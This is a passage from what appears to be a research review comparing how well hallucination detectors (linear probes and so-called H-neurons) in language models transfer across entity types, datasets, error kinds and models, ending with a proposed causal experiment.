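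Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that different types of hallucination have different internal geometry. Their pilot test gives a reason for caution. When they applied the direction from ready-made TruthfulQA answers to Qwen2.5-7B's own answers to TruthfulQA questions, AUROC fell to 0.477, so changing who wrote the answers was enough to make the detector fail. Low cosine similarity is also weak evidence of separate mechanisms, since two dissimilar directions can detect the same property equally well, as Galeone and colleagues found for invented entities.

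### Which transfers researchers have tested

The figures below are AUROCs unless marked as accuracy. The first row recalls the earlier results for Bielik.

| Detector | New entity type | New dataset | New task or kind of error | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brzezinka's familiarity probes | 0.92–0.99 on average | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Obeso and colleagues' entity probes | Not tested separately; trained on all types | 0.86–0.91 on medical answers | 0.85–0.88 on maths | 0.02–0.04 lower on other models' text; not tested on their activations |
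| Gao and colleagues' neurons | Not tested | 63–76% accuracy | 43–97% accuracy on invented entities | Above chance on base versions of the same models |
| Cavus and colleagues' neurons | Not tested | 0.63–0.87 | Not tested | Some neurons shared by Gemma and MedGemma; classifier not tested |
| Vaddi and Vaddi's neurons | Not tested | Not tested within a subject | 0.56 on average | Not tested |
| Dubanowska and colleagues' detectors (Llama-2 7B) | Not tested | 0.48–0.55 | 0.45–0.65 between tasks | Not tested |
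| Detectors in *CHORD* | Not tested | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | Near chance |

*CHORD* trained and tested its detectors on the same mixture of trivia, dialogue, maths, code and tool use, so their good scores within each model do not show that one signal covers the errors in all five.

The table's biggest gaps are in the column for new kinds of error. None of the studies applied a detector trained on factual errors to invented packages or confabulated reasoning. Only one such test covered citations, and Naboulsi's probe for true and false statements did no better than chance on it. The studies also don't report separate scores for associated hallucinations, which Cheang and colleagues' detectors could barely distinguish from correct answers.

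### Is the disagreement about facts?

Whether one signal marks every kind of hallucination depends mostly on what counts as the same mechanism. If it is enough for one classifier to detect different kinds of error, errors on different sets of factual questions share a signal, and mathematical errors may share it too. They don't share one if the same neurons must be involved, but that standard is too strict, because even refitting the classifier on the same dataset selects different neurons.

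A causal standard, under which changing one part of the model must affect both kinds of error, is more useful for judging the entity-recognition explanation. No study here meets that standard. The apparent conflict over H-neurons arises partly because the researchers measured different things. Amplifying the neurons could make a model more compliant, as Gao and colleagues found, even if switching them off barely changes its accuracy.

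It is also unclear how well detectors trained on RAGTruth transfer to other data. Dubanowska and colleagues and *Grounding Probes* used different probes and target datasets, so testing both sets of probes on both targets would answer much of this question.

To test whether one signal causes every kind of error, researchers could suppress one set of neurons while a model answers questions about birthplaces, supplies citations and adds long numbers. They would need to count separately how many errors become correct answers, different errors or abstentions. If false birthplaces and citations became abstentions but the wrong sums stayed the same, the neurons would control whether the model answers rather than errors in general.
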